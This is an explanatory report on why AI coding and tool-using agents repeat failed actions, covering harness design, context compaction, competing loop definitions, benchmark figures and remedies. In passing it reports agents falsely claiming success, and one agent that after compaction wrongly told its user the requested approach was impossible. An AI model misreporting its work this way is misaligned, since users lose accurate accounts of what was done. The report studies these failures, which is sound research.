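# Why AI agents loop unproductively on novel problems and when humans must step in

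## How an AI agent works and where it can get stuck

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It requests an action, such as opening a file or running a test, reads the result, and decides what to do next, often for dozens of unsupervised steps. As of late 2026, the strongest agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They still fail, sometimes in ways that look odd. An agent may repeat the exact action that just failed, keep rewriting its work without improving it, or carry on long after its own test results show that it can't finish alone. It therefore matters when agents fail, how they behave once they are failing, and whether a human gets involved in time.

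A language model by itself only turns text into text. The software around it, called the harness, runs its tool calls, keeps its history and sets its limits. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding harnesses and defines an agent as a model plus a harness. Either the model or the harness can cause a run to go wrong.

### A small repair, step by step

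Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, built a deliberately tiny agent called Ark, whose central loop takes 18 lines of code, and gave it ten maintenance tasks on a toy online shop. The model was OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini. One task was to fix an off-by-one error in the product catalog's pagination (a boundary wrong by exactly one, so that a page of ten products might show nine). The instructions read like an ordinary bug report and did not name the faulty file. A repair of this kind runs roughly as follows:

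1. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model will see when it makes its next choice. It holds standing instructions, a list of the available tools, the bug report, and a record of earlier actions, which is empty at first.
2. The model reads the context and replies with a tool call, a request in a fixed format. Here it asks for a list of the project's files.
3. The harness runs the request and adds the output, called the observation, to the record.
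4. The harness sends the updated context back and the model chooses again. It asks to read the file that handles the catalog, and the next observation contains the faulty line.
5. The model writes a patch. The harness checks that the patch is well formed, asks the user to approve it, applies it and runs the tests.

Ark fixed the pagination bug in six tool calls and 18 seconds.

The model keeps no memory between calls, so if a failed attempt has dropped out of the context, the model can learn of it only from traces in the files. This can easily happen in Ark, which saves money by resending only the four latest steps in full, plus a short list of the files it has read, the searches it has made and whether it has run the tests. A model at step eight can therefore see that it ran the tests at step two, but not what they printed. In the standing instructions, Valente also tells the model not to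 repeat a read or search unless it still lacks information it needs.

### What fits in the context

Larger agents keep far more history than Ark does, but they also have a limit. Every model has a context window, a maximum input size counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives the context window of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as 1,000,000 tokens, and notes that a model's reasoning tends to get worse well before the window is full. When the history grows too long, the harness replaces older parts with something shorter, usually a summary that the model writes. This is context compression, which most coding tools call compaction.

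Deployed agents carry the last summary forward instead of going back to the full transcript each time, mostly because going back is expensive and slow. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that for an 800,000-token session on Claude Fable 5, writing a fresh 100,000-token summary would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes for a single query. The next compression therefore works on a history that already contains the last summary. The full transcript may still be on disk, but whatever the summary left out no longer reaches the model unless the agent looks for it.

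Compression can lose much of the information in an agent's context. Tirmazi and colleagues placed 15,000 items in the context of Anthropic's compression service and told the service that the only later questions would be whether a given item was on the list. The answers to those questions were close to random guesses. An agent faces the same kind of question when it checks whether it has already tried something, but its list of failed attempts is much shorter, so the result may not carry over.

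*Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) describes a more lifelike case. Users of coding agents complain that after compression an agent revives approaches it had already rejected, or redoes finished work. Woolford and Suzuki found an example in their own logs. An agent running Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, had worked out how to do a task exactly as its user (played by another model) asked. Compression came before it had built anything. Afterwards it delivered a workaround and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible. The researchers restarted the session from just before compression. Without compression, the agent kept to its plan in all 15 runs. With compression, it kept to the plan about twice as often under the researchers' own method as under either of two alternatives, over 35 runs each. This is a single case, and the researchers were testing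 their own tool, but the comparison with no compression is fairly clean.

Summaries cause part of the trouble because they mix what the agent observed with what the summarizer guessed. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused each failure. In 29 of them, the agent took that action to carry out a specific entry in the summary.

Losing history can also help a stuck agent. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) describes a search that had gone on for 145 rounds without a candidate answer, while two results pointing to the answer sat unopened in the history. In the test, twelve different compressors each summarized that history. Agents continuing from eleven of the twelve summaries mostly succeeded, and the successful ones took a median of 14 actions, compared with 49 in the original run. GPT-5.6-Sol's summary highlighted both overlooked results, and the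 agent confirmed the answer in three actions. Most of the other summaries never mentioned the key article, but giving the agent a tidier account of what it was looking for was enough.

### How a run ends

In the usual design, the harness keeps running until the model replies with plain text and no tool call. At that point the model may have succeeded, falsely claimed success, given up, or asked the user a question. The harness treats all four the same way, so telling them apart requires a test or a person who reads the message.

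Ark produced a good example of false success. One task was to make the shop reject orders without a customer or products. The agent's patch passed every test it could see, but a hidden test showed that an order whose customer record had no ID still crashed with the wrong kind of error. Agents also commonly gave up early, at least in 2025. *PaperBench* (2025), which asks agents to reproduce AI research papers, named its exit tool "end task" to discourage hasty exits, but models in preliminary runs still often called it very quickly.

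The remaining way to end is to run out of budget. A step budget is the maximum number of steps an agent may take before the harness ends the run, and harnesses may also cap time or money. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026), for instance, tested a coding agent that stopped when the model made no tool call, when it had used up its turns, or after 30 minutes. Defaults differ a great deal between products, and so does what happens when an agent repeats itself. Barbaste and colleagues found the following in versions from July 2026:

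| Harness | What ends a run by default | What happens on repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | the model ends its turn | no automatic check |
| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | the model ends its turn | no automatic check |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | the model ends its turn, or 100 turns pass | five identical tool calls end the run; after 30 turns a model also checks for looping at intervals |
| Hermes (Nous Research) | a final text answer, or 90 iterations | a warning after two identical failures; a halt after eight exists, but is off by default |
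| OpenCode | the model makes no tool call; no step cap | three identical calls in a row trigger a question to the user |
| Pi | the model makes no tool call; no step cap | no check, by design |

Given the spread in the table, the same model could stop after five identical calls in one product and continue indefinitely in another. The table isn't a ranking, though, because a harness with no automatic check may rely on a stronger model, or on a user who is watching and can interrupt the agent, add guidance and let it resume. Any such human action that changes a run under way is an intervention.

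Sometimes an agent's loop has no limit. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a scan of the source code of 6,549 agent projects for cycles that could keep calling a model or tool without an effective limit. The scan led to 68 confirmed faults in 47 projects. In one, the program kept calling the model as long as the model kept requesting web searches, and each round made the history longer. Developers can fix these programming errors by adding a cap. The scan doesn't cover agents that stay within a cap but make no progress, so it doesn't show how often agents loop unproductively in practice.

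A cap on turns limits the cost of a run but does not help the agent finish its task. In an early test, *AgentBench* (2023) ran 27 language models in eight settings, including database queries, web shopping and a simulated household, and recorded how each run ended. "Completed" meant that the model had finished as instructed, whether or not its answer was right. The other outcomes were a full context window, a reply in the wrong format, an action that was not allowed, and an exhausted task limit, chiefly the cap on turns. Exhausted limits were the main reason for unfinished tasks. They ended 24.9% of runs by commercial models and 36.9% of runs by open ones. In a set of lateral-thinking puzzles, they ended 82.5% of runs across all models.

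Repetition was behind many of these. In more than 90% of the runs that hit the limit, at least two replies within the last ten rounds were nearly the same, with a text-overlap score of 0.8 or higher out of 1. In one transcript, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo was looking for a bar of soap in a simulated bathroom. It opened cabinet 1, found a cloth, closed the cabinet and asked to examine cabinet 2. It hadn't walked over to cabinet 2, so the simulator reported on cabinet 1 again. The model apologized for the confusion and went back to cabinet 1. It opened that cabinet five times, and each time it wrote that it should search elsewhere. All the models in that test are long out of date, so its percentages aren't a reliable description of agents in 2026.

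### Three failures that look alike

From the outside, a stuck agent looks like any other running agent. It may be stuck for at least three different reasons, and a remedy for one can leave the others unsolved. Suppose the test in the pagination repair keeps failing.

The agent might submit the same patch again or rerun the test without having changed anything, repeating a failed action as gpt-3.5-turbo did with the cabinet. Repetition that brings neither new information nor progress is an unproductive loop. But rerunning a test can be sensible if, for example, a server was still starting up the first time.

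Or the agent might write a different patch every round while the test keeps failing or a second test breaks. The agent is attempting self-correction, which means trying to find and repair errors in its own earlier output, but it isn't improving. A harness that looks for identical tool calls wouldn't detect this. Retrying can work, but that depends largely on whether the feedback contains something the agent can use. In AgentBench, Anthropic's claude-2 wrote a database query that failed twice and ran on the third attempt, because each error message pointed to another name that needed quoting and the model used the hint.

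The third possibility is that no patch would help, perhaps because the test needs a database password that only the user has. The agent is then at an impasse, a point from which it cannot finish without outside help. The error message in its context may even show that the password is missing. If the agent keeps editing code anyway, the failure is over-persistence, which means continuing fruitless attempts after its own evidence shows that it needs help. To avoid this, the agent has to recognize that it is stuck and act on that, for example by asking the user, because better debugging won't solve the problem.

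An agent can also make the opposite mistake, a premature handoff, by giving up or calling a human before it tries reasonable steps that could have worked. OpenAI's gpt-4 came close to this in the same bathroom. After checking the cabinets, the sinks and the toilet, it announced that the task had failed because the room contained no soap. The simulator had no action for declaring failure and returned "Nothing happens," so gpt-4 kept looking and found the soap on the countertop.

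## What counts as an unproductive loop

Unproductive loops are hard to measure because a program can easily compare two tool calls but can't easily tell whether the agent has learned anything or is closer to finishing. Researchers therefore count something simpler that tends to accompany being stuck. They use at least five definitions, which differ in what they count, so the same run can be an unproductive loop under one definition but not under another.

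### Five definitions

The simplest definition, exact repetition, is based only on the agent's actions. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counts a run as repetitive when the agent calls the same tool with exactly the same arguments (the inputs, such as a file name) for three or more turns in a row, regardless of what the tool returns.

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, also look at the result. In their notation, *a*ₜ is the tool call at step *t* and *o*ₜ is the observation that comes back. A function κ tidies each call so that extra spaces or a different order of arguments don't matter. Every step then has a signature:

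*x*ₜ = (κ(*a*ₜ), *o*ₜ)

Under the repeated-observation rule, step *t* is a repeat if its observation *x*ₜ matches the observation *x*ᵢ from some earlier step *i* byte for byte, even if the two steps are far apart. A run loops if it contains at least one repeat.

A third definition, the recurring-sequence rule, counts repeated sequences of actions as loops and ignores observations. Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, had language models solve a mechanical puzzle and defined a loop as any subsequence of three or more actions that appears at least twice in the same run. An action in the puzzle is just the choice of which part to move, so it is easy to tell when two actions are the same. For a coding agent, someone has to decide whether two different edits to one file count as the same action. *CANDID* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer through its screen,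 treats nearby clicks as the same action but compares typed text in full. It checks for repeating patterns of two to four actions and then has a model confirm that the agent is stuck.

*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) leaves the whole comparison to a language model. The agent is looping if a group of *k* consecutive steps is followed by another *k* steps that repeat its meaning with no observable progress. This semantic rule comes closest to what people mean by a loop, but it is slow, because the model has to compare many pairs of groups. In 20 sample runs with GPT-4o as the judge, loop detection took about 85 seconds, longer than the check for any other type of failure. The judge's mistakes also become mistakes in loop detection. With GPT-4o or GPT-5.1, the full system identified the right type of failure in only 42% to 46% of 303 runs with deliberately inserted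 faults, though that figure covers ten types of failure, including loops.

The last definition concerns the reasoning an agent writes before it acts. Seah and colleagues call reasoning stagnant when two consecutive steps have a Jaccard similarity above 75%. When computed on words, this is the number of distinct words the two steps share divided by the number of distinct words across both.

Definitions also differ on how many repeats count as an unproductive loop. Chen and colleagues count a single repeat. *Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) requires the agent to choose the same action three times in the same observed state. The state must be the same because repeating an action can be useful once the state has changed. OpenHands, an open-source coding harness, requires four identical results.

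### The definitions applied to one run

Suppose an agent is repairing a version of the pagination bug described earlier. The run below is hypothetical.

| Step | Action | Observation | Definitions that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open the catalog code | the code | none |
| 2 | patch a comparison in the code | "saved" | none |
| 3 | restart the test server | "restarted" | none |
| 4 | run the tests | nine products, expected ten (0.41 seconds) | none |
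| 5 | open the server log | a request at 10:02 | none |
| 6 | patch the same comparison, written another way | "saved" | semantic |
| 7 | restart the test server | "restarted" | semantic, recurring sequence, repeated observation |
| 8 | run the tests | nine products, expected ten (0.38 seconds) | semantic, recurring sequence |
| 9 | open the server log | requests at 10:02 and 10:05 | semantic, recurring sequence |
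| 10 | open the settings file | the page size is set to nine | stagnant reasoning |

Exact repetition finds nothing here, since the agent never makes the same call twice in a row.

The repeated-observation rule matches only step 7, where the agent restarts the server. The restart gives the agent no new information, but the second patch has no effect without it. The failed test at step 8 doesn't count as a repeat, but only because its running time differs by three hundredths of a second. If the test tool didn't print the time, the rule would match step 8 too, even though the agent has just learned that its second patch doesn't work either.

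Steps 7 to 9 repeat steps 3 to 5 exactly, so the recurring-sequence rule matches them. It would match them even if the second patch had fixed the bug, because the rule doesn't depend on results. The semantic rule gives the most sensible answer, provided the judge notices that the two patches are effectively the same.

Checking for stagnant reasoning requires text that isn't in the table. Before step 9 the agent writes, "The page still shows nine products, so something sets the limit too low. I will open the log." Before step 10 it writes the same thing with "settings" in place of "log". The two texts share 15 of 17 distinct words, or 88%, so the rule flags the step at which the agent finds the fault. It misses the bad idea the agent repeats at steps 2 and 6, because those steps aren't consecutive.

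### Hard cases

An agent waiting for a slow job, such as a long software build, may check every minute whether it has finished. The exact-repetition rule flags this as a loop at the third check. The repeated-observation rule flags it if the job keeps printing the same status, such as "running", but not if it prints a changing percentage, such as "62% complete". Neither rule accounts for how long the build should take, which a person would want to know before calling this a loop.

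Retrying after a temporary fault resembles a loop even more closely. If a request to a server times out twice and works the third time, the repeated-observation rule matches the second attempt, and the exact-repetition rule matches the successful third attempt. Recovering from errors is a normal part of successful work. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports that 71% of successful runs by command-line coding agents recovered from at least one error. Agents responded to an error message in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs while recovery was still possible.

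The opposite case is a call that keeps succeeding without advancing the task. *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (armincat, 2026) describes an internal data agent at the company Funnel, where GLM-5.2 repeated a successful database query 113 times in one run and 254 times in another. In one of these cases, the tool showed only the first 20 rows, and the model kept running the query to get the rest. Exact repetition would match if the calls were consecutive, and the repeated-observation rule would match if the same rows came back in the same order. *The Cognitive Bandwidth Bottleneck* (2025), however, counts an action as repetitive only if the environment has already given negative feedback. None of the 254 queries would meet that condition, because no error message ever appeared.

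The model was only part of the cause. According to armincat, the tool descriptions were ambiguous, some saved instructions named tables that didn't exist, and the harness had no guard against repeated calls. Claude Opus 4.8 got past most of these problems. GLM-5.2 responded more than twice as fast per call, but it made 19 tool calls per task, compared with 11 for Opus, and took 14% longer overall.

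Fixation is the hardest case for automatic rules. An agent might decide that a login page has a weak password and try one list of common passwords after another, with a different command and explanation each time. Every rule that compares text will miss this. *TokenEconomizer* (2026) uses a model judge, which considers the agent stuck if it repeats the same kind of edit, test or failure without progress, but not if the failures are changing or it is exploring new hypotheses. Applying this distinction still requires judgment, because the tenth password list may work.

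Sometimes there are no failures to compare. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) found coding agents, mainly OpenHands and AutoCodeRover, that wrote one fix after another without testing any. It also found repeated searches. Some were reasonable because the earlier search had returned nothing, but in others the agent ignored results it already had.

### Two rules on the same runs

The joint testing exercise of January 2026 shows how much the choice of rule matters, because it applied two rules to the same models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes and related offices, ran the exercise. One strand tested agents for fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Only the other strand, which covered cybersecurity and was led by the UK's AI Security Institute, measured repetition.

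Seah and colleagues tested two open models, which they call Model E and Model F, on "capture the flag" tasks, where an agent solves a security puzzle to find a hidden string. They used 40 professional-level tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 tasks from Intercode, which proved much easier. The agents could run shell commands and Python code, and they had ten attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

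| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Same tool call three or more times in a row | 28.9% of samples | 12.4% of samples |
| Stagnant reasoning | 55.3% of samples | 3.6% of samples |
| Gave up, among failed runs | under 10% | about 40% |
| Ran out of tokens, among failed Cybench runs | about 81% | 19% |

Model E looped a little more than twice as often as Model F when loops were defined by exact repetition, and about fifteen times as often when they were defined by stagnant reasoning. Seah and colleagues don't make clear whether the first two rows cover both benchmarks, but the two rules give such different ratios that this probably matters little. Comparing across studies is riskier. Model E's 28.9% is almost the same as the 29.0% that Chen and colleagues report for Qwen3-8B with its full history, but they count a run as looping after a single repeat at any distance.

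Model F's figures are low partly because it tends to give up early, which leaves it less time to repeat itself. Model E usually kept going until it ran out of tokens, but doubling the limit to 5 million tokens barely changed its success rate on Cybench.

The printed examples also show how rough both rules are. In the example of exact repetition, an agent typed "HEAD NORTH" three times. The wording suggests a text adventure, in which each move north could lead to a different place. In the example of stagnant reasoning, an agent was trying to quit. It wrote on two consecutive turns that the system was unresponsive and that it was giving up, but the run continued. That repetition may be due as much to the harness as to the model.

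Failed runs were also far longer than successful ones. With the standard prompt they averaged 133 messages, compared with 28 for successes.

### Repetition in teams of agents and in IT work

Other researchers have classified failures by reading the records of runs. The best-known scheme, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), names 14 types of failure. It is based on an analysis of more than 1,600 runs in seven frameworks. Some of the failures can arise only in teams, such as a breakdown in communication between agents. MAST usefully separates step repetition from being unaware of termination conditions, which means failing to recognize when to stop.

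*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied MAST to 310 runs of ITBench, a benchmark in which agents diagnose faults in running computer systems. In the table, recall is the average score on the task itself.

| Model | Runs | Mean recall | Types of failure per failed run | Runs that lost the conversation history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100 | 75.5% | 2.6 | none |
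| Kimi-K2 | 105 | 28.6% | 4.7 | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 105 | 12.4% | 5.3 | 24% |

Kimi-K2 repeated steps in more than 90% of its *successful* runs. Gemini-3-Flash repeated steps less in its failed runs than in its successful ones, and Sebin and colleagues suggest that it sometimes failed because it didn't check often enough. Some repetition is normal in this work, since an engineer who has restarted a service will query the same measurement several times to see whether the service is recovering. They therefore class step repetition as a flaw that doesn't necessarily make a run fail. Failing to recognize when to stop was more serious, and it was up by 43% in Kimi-K2's failed runs.

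Kimi-K2 also acted inconsistently with its reasoning at some point in 92% of its failures, which a comparison of reasoning steps would miss. Often it identified the right next step and then ran a redundant or irrelevant command. In about a quarter of its failed runs, it drifted off the task, typically by abandoning the incident to debug its own investigation scripts, which an agent can do without ever repeating a command.

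### Why the correlation with failure proves little

Looping runs fail more often. Chen and colleagues found this in all six Qwen3 and Gemini models they compared. In one of Zenkri and Brock's puzzle experiments, which used GPT-4o, the correlation between looping and success was −0.69. Loops may cause failure, but there are at least two other explanations.

First, failure gives an agent more time to loop. A successful agent stops, while a failing one often continues until it gives up or its budget runs out. In the joint exercise, successful runs averaged 28 messages and failed runs averaged 133. If every message had the same 1% chance of being a repeat, a 28-message run would have about a 25% chance of containing at least one repeat, and a 133-message run about a 74% chance. Loops would appear strongly linked to failure even if they had done no harm.

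Hard or broken tasks could also produce both the looping and the failure. In the joint exercise, a model that scanned the Intercode transcripts reported repetitive actions and fixation much more often on hard tasks than on easy ones. Some tasks were faulty. One gave a filename as "encrypt.txt" when the file was "encrypt.py", and Seah and colleagues blame that mistake for four failures in ten attempts. An agent that keeps looking for a missing file is looping and may well fail, but the looping didn't make the task hard.

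Comparing the lengths of failed and successful runs can mislead if task difficulty is ignored. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed coding runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, but didn't adjust for difficulty. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) had enough data to do so, with 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 software bugs. Every agent's failed runs were again longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But when agents were compared on the same bug, using the 416 bugs that some fixed and others didn't, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed ones.

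The second comparison is between different agents, and the better ones may simply be more thorough, so it doesn't show that longer runs help. Length is also not the same as looping. On one bug, two agents each took 32 steps and got caught in a cycle of failed patches. The agent running Kimi-K2 had read the code first and eventually broke out, but the one running GPT-4 had started patching at the first step and never recovered.

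Less repetition doesn't guarantee better results either. In the joint exercise, Model E looped far more than Model F but still solved more Intercode tasks with the standard prompt (67.5% against 56.5%). When the testers raised Model E's temperature (the randomness of its output) from 0.55 to 1.15, it made more than twice as many distinct tool calls, but its average score fell by 39%.

Better evidence comes from experiments that interrupt the loop and leave the rest of the agent unchanged. Yu and colleagues did this with Jev, a fast model that scores a list of permitted actions without writing out any reasoning. Whenever Jev was about to take an action for the third time in the same observed state, the software substituted the highest-scoring action that hadn't reached that limit. Success rose from 77.6% to 88.8% on simulated household tasks, from 39% to 62% on a map-reading game and from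 54% to 66% on a cooking game. The software used no stronger model, so repetition was causing some of Jev's failures in these games. But the games always supplied a list of other actions, which a coding agent doesn't have.

Training language models to avoid loops has had more mixed results. Chen and colleagues cut the share of Qwen3-8B's runs that contained a loop from 57.3% to 6.1%, but its success rate hardly changed, and the main effect was to make its failed runs shorter. The success rates of two larger Qwen3 models rose by about seven percentage points each.

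## Why agents repeat actions that have already failed

When a tool call fails, most harnesses add the call and its error message to the context and ask the model to continue. In experiments on very small models, this made the model more likely to repeat the failed call, apparently because it could copy the call from the context. Experiments on a somewhat larger model found almost the opposite: the agent repeated itself most when the record of what it had done was missing. Deleting failed calls from the history to prevent copying could therefore leave the agent without a record of what it has tried, while keeping them word for word to preserve that record could lead the model to copy them.

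### Copying the failed call

Language models tend to repeat patterns already in the text they are continuing. Researchers trace part of this tendency to induction heads, components that find an earlier passage resembling the current one and raise the probability of whatever followed it. Suppose an agent has tried to save a report using a malformed argument in the tool call, and the failed call is in its context. When the agent starts another call to the same tool, this tendency makes the same file name and malformed argument more likely.

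Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured how much a recorded failure changes the chance of a repeat. The measure is called corrective gain. It compares the probability of the model writing the failed call before the attempt with the probability of it writing the same call once the failure is on record:

*G* = log *p*(before) − log *p*(after)

The gain is positive if the record made a repeat less likely and negative if it made one more likely. It is measured in nats because the logarithms are natural, and one nat is a factor of about 2.7. If a call had a 1% chance before it failed and a 5% chance afterwards, its corrective gain would be log(0.01/0.05), or −1.61 nats.

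The record changes two things at once, since it puts the text of the call into the context and also tells the model that the call failed. To separate them, Gumaan added a neutral version of the context, in which the tool replied only "Call recorded." This splits the gain into a surface-form term, for the presence of the text, and a meaning term, for the news that it failed:

surface-form term = log *p*(neutral reply) − log *p*(before)

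meaning term = log *p*(error message) − log *p*(neutral reply)

The two terms add up to −*G*. If the call in the example had a 4% chance after the neutral reply, the surface-form term would be 1.39 nats and the meaning term 0.22. A model that made good use of error messages would have a meaning term negative enough to cancel the effect of copying.

Gumaan tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, from the SmolLM2, Qwen and Llama families. The main environment was a simulated office with twelve tools for files, contacts, calendars and messages. Gumaan took correct tool calls and broke each in a fixed way, for example by dropping a required argument or writing a date in the wrong format, so that every model faced the same mistakes.

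The corrective gain was negative for all six models, and in at least 90% of each model's cases. On average, recording the failure made each token of the failed call about 2.8 times as likely. Gumaan also compared the failed call with the correct call and two other wrong ones. Recording the failure raised the failed call's share of the probability from 0.06 to 0.54.

A higher probability doesn't always change what the agent writes. When the models always chose the most likely next token, they reproduced the failed call word for word in an average of 19% of cases after the failure and in none before it. The smallest SmolLM2 model did so in 43% of cases, while Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B never did.

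The surface-form term accounted for 83% of the effect in the office environment. Three of the models also repaired broken Python functions, with real error messages from the Python interpreter. The results for SmolLM2-360M, in nats, show how the terms differed between the two settings:

| | Office tool calls | Program repair |
|---|---|---|
| Surface-form term | +16.08 | +71.02 |
| Meaning term | +2.54 | −0.67 |
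| Total increase in log-probability | +18.62 | +70.35 |

The totals for program repair are larger mainly because a function is several times as long as a tool call. In program repair, the error message made the model less likely to repeat the failed program, but copying had an opposite effect about a hundred times as strong. In the office tasks, the error message made a repeat slightly more likely, perhaps because it mentions the tool and the argument again.

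The model was nearly as likely to repeat a failed call after a detailed error message that named the correct argument as after a one-word error. Quoting the failed call in the error message, as many tools do, raised the log-probability of a repeat by 0.7 nats, and a second failure of the same call raised it by 3.3. After a failure, the log-probability of the failed call rose by 17.4 nats on average. The correct call also became more likely, because it shares most of its text with the failed one, but its log-probability rose by only 4.3 nats.

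These results make copying a convincing explanation for very small models. They don't show that induction heads are responsible, because Gumaan measured the models' outputs and not their internal parts.

### Losing the record

In *DeLoop*, Chen and colleagues studied repeats of successful tool calls as well as failed ones. Their main environment, CodeGym, turns coding problems into puzzles that an agent solves through tool calls. In one puzzle, Qwen3-8B had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server and got a position, but never marked that server as visited, so when it later ran the same search twice more, it got the same position.

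Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs when it had its full history. The rate rose to 57.3% when the harness summarized older steps each time the history passed 4,096 tokens, and to 64.7% when the limit was 2,048 tokens.

Compression changes more than the record of past calls, so Chen and colleagues also tested the effect of removing that record directly. At 300 points shortly after a compression, they had Qwen3-8B choose its next action with and without the latest completed call and its result in the context. The agent repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it.

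A further test looked at which part of the record matters. At 150 points where the agent had looped, Chen and colleagues rebuilt the context in several ways and measured how often the agent chose the looping call:

| What the context contains | Agent chooses the call |
|---|---|
| The history before the call first ran | 73.7% |
| The same, plus a note that the agent proposed the call but did not run it | 73.9% |
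| The same, plus a note that also gives the result | 29.0% |
| The full record of running the call | 16.5% |
| The full history with that record removed | 53.3% |

Knowing the call's result made a large difference, but having planned the call made none. This makes sense for a search, since an agent that already has the answer has less reason to search for it.

A complete record doesn't prevent loops, which still occurred at a rate of 29.0% with full history. Part of the reason may be that small risks add up over a run. Even a 3.3% chance of an unhelpful repeat at each step would affect about a third of twelve-step runs, and these runs were roughly that long. The agent chose the call again only 4.9% of the time immediately after it had run, but the record of the call had less effect as more history followed it.

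With compressed history, 25.2% of runs repeated a call that was still recorded verbatim in the context, close to the rate with full history. Another 32.1% repeated only calls that the harness had already summarized. Most of the added loops therefore came from actions whose original record was gone.

Asking for summaries that explicitly list past actions did not solve this, as agents still looped in 52.0% to 62.7% of runs. Chen and colleagues conclude that the agent often fails to use a record it has. Errors in the summaries may also contribute, since Qwen3-8B writes them and could leave out or garble some calls. When the researchers put a correct one-line record in the summary, it reduced repeats about as well as the original text did.

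The effect of compression isn't universal either. Llama-3.1-8B looped in 44.0% of runs with its full history and 43.7% with compression.

### How both results can hold

The two sets of experiments tested different kinds of action. Gumaan built the failed calls by hand, and before the failure none of the models would have produced them as their most likely output. A record of the failed call could hardly make such calls rarer, so any effect was likely to make them more common. Chen and colleagues tested calls that the agent had chosen itself. At the points where it looped, the agent would have chosen them about 74% of the time even if it had not run them before, so the record had to counteract a strong existing preference.

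When Gumaan let a model make its own mistakes, the results looked much more like those of Chen and colleagues. Qwen2.5-0.5B attempted 24 office tasks, with up to six steps for each. With the usual record of failures, 31% of its failed actions exactly repeated an earlier failed one, compared with 80% when failed steps were deleted. The model always took the most likely next token, so deleting a failed step restored the context that had produced the mistake, and the model repeated it. Random sampling would make an exact repeat less certain, but the same context would still favor the same call.

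An agent repeats a failed call when whatever led to it the first time is still there and nothing in the context outweighs it. A record of the failure is evidence against the call, but a very small model can also copy the call from that record. Gumaan concludes that the context must change after a failure, and that the change must not be the failed call itself.

The second half of that rule may matter less in larger models. At another set of 150 looping points, Qwen3-8B repeated the call 15.3% of the time with the verbatim record, 17.6% with a one-line description and 43.3% with no record. If the verbatim text had been causing much copying, the description should have led to fewer repeats. But most of these calls had worked, so this isn't a clean test of copying after failures.

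Deleting failed actions from an agent's history can sometimes help. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) paused runs in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, a quarter or half of the way through. They changed only the history, then let the agent continue from the same state with the same number of actions left. Adding one failed action and its error message lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 4.7 percentage points, and adding three lowered it by 8.2 to 8.8.

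Longer histories lower success whatever they contain, so the researchers also added neutral text of the same length. Adding failures lowered success by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than adding neutral text did. This fits self-conditioning, a tendency to make more errors when the history already contains errors. Removing one existing failure raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points, and removing two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0, although the two ranges come from different sets of runs.

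Timing is one possible reason for the difference from Gumaan's result. By the middle of a run, an agent may have moved past an old failure, so deleting the record of it doesn't necessarily return the agent to the same decision. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it suggests that a record is most useful while the agent could still make the same mistake.

### Old errors in stored memories

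Some agents keep notes from one task to the next, and an error in those notes can outlast the run that produced it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a cycle it calls error reproduction. Suppose an agent wrongly concludes that it should always restart a server before reading its log, and saves this as a rule. It follows the rule in later tasks, so the records of those tasks are full of restarts. When it next looks through its records for lessons, it may derive the same rule again, even if someone has deleted the original.

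Their proposed remedy is to store what happened but not the lessons drawn from it. The agent writes fresh guidance for each task from the stored records, uses it once and throws it away. The researchers compared this with keeping the guidance for later tasks:

| Model | Environment | Success, guidance discarded | Success, guidance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
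| Llama-4-Scout | WebShop (online shopping) | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | WebShop (online shopping) | 54.0% | 47.3% |

On ALFWorld, Llama-4-Scout with the kept guidance did about as badly as a basic agent with no memory, which succeeded 29.3% of the time. Performance dropped much less for Qwen3-Coder-Next, which was better at the tasks to begin with.

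The comparison shows that keeping guidance hurt in these settings, but it doesn't establish the cycle, because a wrong rule can do damage if the agent just keeps reading it. The evidence that old errors produce new rules is a correlation between earlier and later rules. Discarding the guidance can't fully prevent old errors from producing new rules, since the stored records still show what the agent did while following it.

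### Changing what the agent sees or may do

Gumaan's 24 office tasks with Qwen2.5-0.5B allow a direct comparison of several simple remedies:

| What the harness does with a failed call | Failed actions that repeat an earlier one | Runs that end in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and the error | 31% | 29% | 10 |
| Keeps both and tells the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 17% | 14 |
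| Replaces the call with a description of the failure | 16% | 8% | 8 |
| Deletes the failed step | 80% | 67% | 8 |
| Keeps both but bans the exact string | 8% | 12% | 10 |
| Replaces the call and bans the string | 7% | 4% | 8 |

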